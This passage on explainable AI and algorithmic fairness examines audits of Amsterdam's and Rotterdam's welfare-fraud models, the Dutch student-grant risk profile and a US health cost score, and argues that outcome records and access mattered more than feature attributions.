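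The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, staff had labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50 labelled cases. Unlabelled Western applicants then count as 0.83 each and unlabelled non-Western applicants as 1.25, so that each group still adds up to about 100. When the model is retrained on the reweighted data, inputs that mainly tell the two groups apart are less useful for predicting the label.

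Reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

In mid-2023 the city piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the Algorithm Register from April to July.) The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

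The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may have contributed, because a pilot of a few months produces few wrongly flagged people in each group.

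In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model. The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment among the model's advantages.

### Who could check Amsterdam's work

Amsterdam found the bias by comparing outcomes before and during the pilot. The city could have made the same comparisons with a model that nobody could read. It also did not need to know which of the 15 inputs had caused the first bias to reweight the data.

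With an additive model, the city could have calculated how much each input contributed to the gap, as in the table for Dana's bank. If one input, such as housing, had caused most of the gap, the city could have considered removing it. Repeating the calculation after the pilot might have shown which input's effect had changed. The published analysis compares errors between groups but does not trace them to particular inputs, so this benefit of a readable model is possible but not demonstrated.

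The city's openness mattered more. Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents and, to its surprise, received them at once. Outsiders could see how the city had trained the model, chosen a measure and changed the weights. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them. The reporters had to trust the totals they received, which covered eight ways of dividing the applicants. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the conclusions stayed the same.

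*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls this property auditability, a system's capacity to be independently evaluated whether or not it is explainable. Auditability depends on records, documents and access. Amsterdam also had a readable model, but the audit relied mainly on the records.

### Changing one input at a time in Rotterdam

In Rotterdam, by contrast, reporters obtained the model itself but not the results of the investigations, so they couldn't calculate how often it had wrongly flagged people.

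Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and the city selected about 1,000 people a year from the top tenth for investigation. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, too many to read. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the reporters made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and it handed over the model after they raised the possibility of going to court. They got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts (Feathers, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

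Lighthouse Reports first compared the scores of actual groups, such as men and women. It then made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, and ran the model on both. Any difference between the copies had to come from that one input. These are some of the results:

| Characteristic | Comparison of actual groups | Changing only that input |
|---|---|---|
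| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to have a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |

The second column of results, which explains the model, shows that the number of children itself had little effect on parents' scores. Most of their disadvantage came from related inputs, such as the length of past relationships, so deleting the number of children would not have removed it. For women, comparing the actual groups understated the problem because other inputs partly offset the effect of sex. In a second, artificial dataset, men were slightly more likely than women to get a high score, yet changing a person's sex to female still raised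 the score. An auditor who saw only those scores might have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

Changing inputs one at a time can also understate a problem. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. When the reporters changed the inputs that measure skill in Dutch all at once, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Some altered records may describe very unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The artificial dataset mostly gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the findings depended on oddities of the training data.

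The test also showed that age affected the score more than any other input, and that young people scored highest. This made a gap in the training data look more serious. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model's highest scores were based on very few examples.

The reporters could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken more rules, so the scores alone do not prove that the model was wrong about them. But under Dutch equality law, how a city selects people can matter even if the selection is accurate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

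### When and why Rotterdam stopped

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) gives conflicting accounts of how Rotterdam's model ended. According to its summary, the city discontinued the model in 2023 after the reporters' investigation, but its table lists the model as in service from 2018 to 2021.

The city's records support the earlier date. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city developed the last version in 2020 and finished the investigations based on it during 2021. In a September 2023 letter titled *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, the city told its council that it had last used the model in 2021. By then it had also paused work on a successor, and it had told the council so in June, less than four months after the reporters published their findings. The reporting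 may have contributed to the pause, but the letter does not give a reason for it.

The reporters therefore did not stop the model. In early 2021, the city's internal audit department and then its independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) had asked for more transparency and better protection against bias. The court's summary, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warned that low literacy could be a proxy and lead to biased results. The WIRED version of the investigation, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, also links the pause to external auditors. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias that the city could not remove.

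This case is a modest success for explanation in the broad sense. The Court of Audit could recognise a likely proxy from the model's inputs, without the reporters' experiment. The experiment showed how large the effect was, and Rotterdam accepted the experiment's overall findings. The city also came to agree that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

Knowing the inputs did not make the bias easy to remove. In 2021 the city deleted inputs including sex and several measures of language, according to Van Schie and colleagues. It kept the number of children, the length of the current relationship, and a mother's age when she first gave birth. If only mothers have a value for that last input, a model could use it to identify women.

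In January 2023 the city was choosing people for investigation at random. This gives everyone the same chance of selection, whatever their background, but finds fewer broken rules. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, often by mistake. The city's evaluation had found the model 50% better than random selection. If those figures are right, 100 investigations would find about 32 cases with the model and 21 without it.

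### Home visits to Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Until 2023 the agency that pays the grants, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whose address to check, sometimes by visiting the student's home. The profile was a set of simple rules that anyone who had seen them could have understood. They were based on the student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' address.

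The first public evidence of discrimination was a count of outcomes. According to van Schie and colleagues, a group of lawyers reported in June 2023 that 97% of 397 clients accused of fraud had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone accused, but the figure was high enough to warrant investigation. The inputs to the risk score were still secret three months later.

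Auditors then connected the outcomes to the rules, using group totals from the national statistics office because DUO did not record students' ethnic background. The profile gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education and to those who lived near their parents, and students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in both groups. Living near one's parents is plausibly connected to the fraud, since it is easier to pretend to move a few streets away, but it is harder to see why vocational students would be more likely to lie about their address.

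In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, an average of about €6,000 each. It returned fines and the grants it had reclaimed because the selection had been unlawful. Students did not have to prove that they had lived away from home, which many could hardly have done years later.

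The rules helped show that the discrimination was indirect and identify the criteria that had caused it. But they had been simple for over a decade, and this protected no one because the people who could read them did not compare results between groups. Many public bodies cannot easily make that comparison because they have no data on ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that instead looks for clusters of similar people who get unusually high scores. It needs no data on ethnicity, but someone still has to recognise that a cluster of vocational students, for example, includes many people with a migration background.

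### A health score that predicted cost

The clearest case of an explanation leading to a repair comes from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) compared the scores with the medical records of about 50,000 Black and white patients at one large hospital.

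The score did not use race as an input, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The cause was that the developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

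A feature attribution would probably not have revealed this. It would have shown that earlier bills and diagnoses raised a patient's score, as one would expect. The useful explanation was a single fact about the model's purpose. This fact was not secret, but it became informative only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of illness.

It also suggested a repair, which was to change what the model predicts. The researchers trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The developer of the commercial score repeated the analysis on its own national data. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients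 by 84%. This result comes from existing records, so it shows who would have qualified for help but not whether their health would have improved.

If the hospital had known only that the scores were unequal, it could have added points for Black patients or reweighted the data, as Amsterdam did. Either change might have reduced the gap but left a model that still rated patients as healthier when less had been spent on their care. The same error could harm other patients who have difficulty getting care, such as people in rural areas.

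### Why a zero for ethnicity proves nothing

An agency accused of discrimination may reply that ethnicity had no effect on its scores. This can be true of the model and still be no defence. Suppose an agency adds 30 risk points for anyone who has failed a language test, and ignores ethnicity. If 60% of migrants and 10% of other people have failed the test, the average effect on each group's score is:

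Migrants: 0.60 × 30 = 18 points

Others: 0.10 × 30 = 3 points

Migrants score 15 points higher entirely because of a proxy for ethnicity, but the attribution for ethnicity itself is zero. The explanation is completely faithful to the model, because changing a person's recorded ethnicity would not change the score.

An input can be both a proxy and a legitimate reason for a higher score, so adding up the attributions of all the proxies does not solve the problem. A migrant who fails a language test may also find it harder to understand the rules on reporting income, and so make more mistakes. To separate the two, an auditor would have to check whether failing the test predicts mistakes among people of the same background. The health score is even harder to audit, because the bias was in its target and would have remained if the developers had removed every proxy they could name.

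A nonzero attribution is better evidence because it shows that the model uses the characteristic, but the auditor still has to find out what effect this has. A bank might include sex because women repay more often than men with the same credit history, and leaving it out would make the model underestimate how often women repay.

Explanations can also be made to mislead. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites research in which LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations of biased models. Auditors should therefore prefer their own tests of a model to its owner's explanations.

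### The general claim that explanations promote fairness

Researchers often claim that explainable AI makes decisions fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines 175 articles that make such claims and sorts the claims into seven types. Some claims are that explanations help people measure unfairness, find its source or reduce it, while others are only that people who see an explanation perceive the decision as fairer.

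"A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI" found that many claims about these benefits were vague, lacked an account of what fairness requires, or went beyond what explanation methods can do. It asks researchers to specify the method, the kind of fairness, who benefits and how the explanation helps. The cases in this section show why such detail is useful. Saying that "explanations help with fairness" is misleading about Amsterdam, where counts of wrong flags exposed the bias. The health score supports a narrower claim, that an auditor who knows what a model is trained to predict can find the cause of an unequal outcome.

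Making a biased decision seem fairer can be harmful if it discourages people from challenging it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to guess a person's occupation from a short biography. Participants also saw an AI's recommendation, with the words that had influenced it highlighted. When those words were obviously about gender, participants more often overruled recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to accept incorrect recommendations that matched the stereotypes. The explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Proxies pose a similar problem, since the most harmful ones look like good reasons for a decision.

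The parole experiment with charts of an AI's bias cannot support the claim that explanations promote fairness, because its charts were random. Better evidence comes from audits, in which experts have time, access to many decisions and some way to get the model changed.

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) identifies five types of hazard in the whole process around Rotterdam's model, including the staff, the rules and the data. It concludes that explanation methods could often address only a small fraction of them. Several would have remained even if the model had been interpretable.

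Rotterdam's training data, for example, included people whom the city had investigated because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If investigators examine a group more closely, they find more mistakes in it, and a model trained on their results may rate the group as riskier than it is. A perfect explanation of the model would show which characteristics raised the score, but not that the city had searched for mistakes unevenly. For its successor model, Rotterdam planned to use interpretable methods and to train only on people it had selected at random. Random selection would have dealt with this source of bias even if nobody could understand the model.
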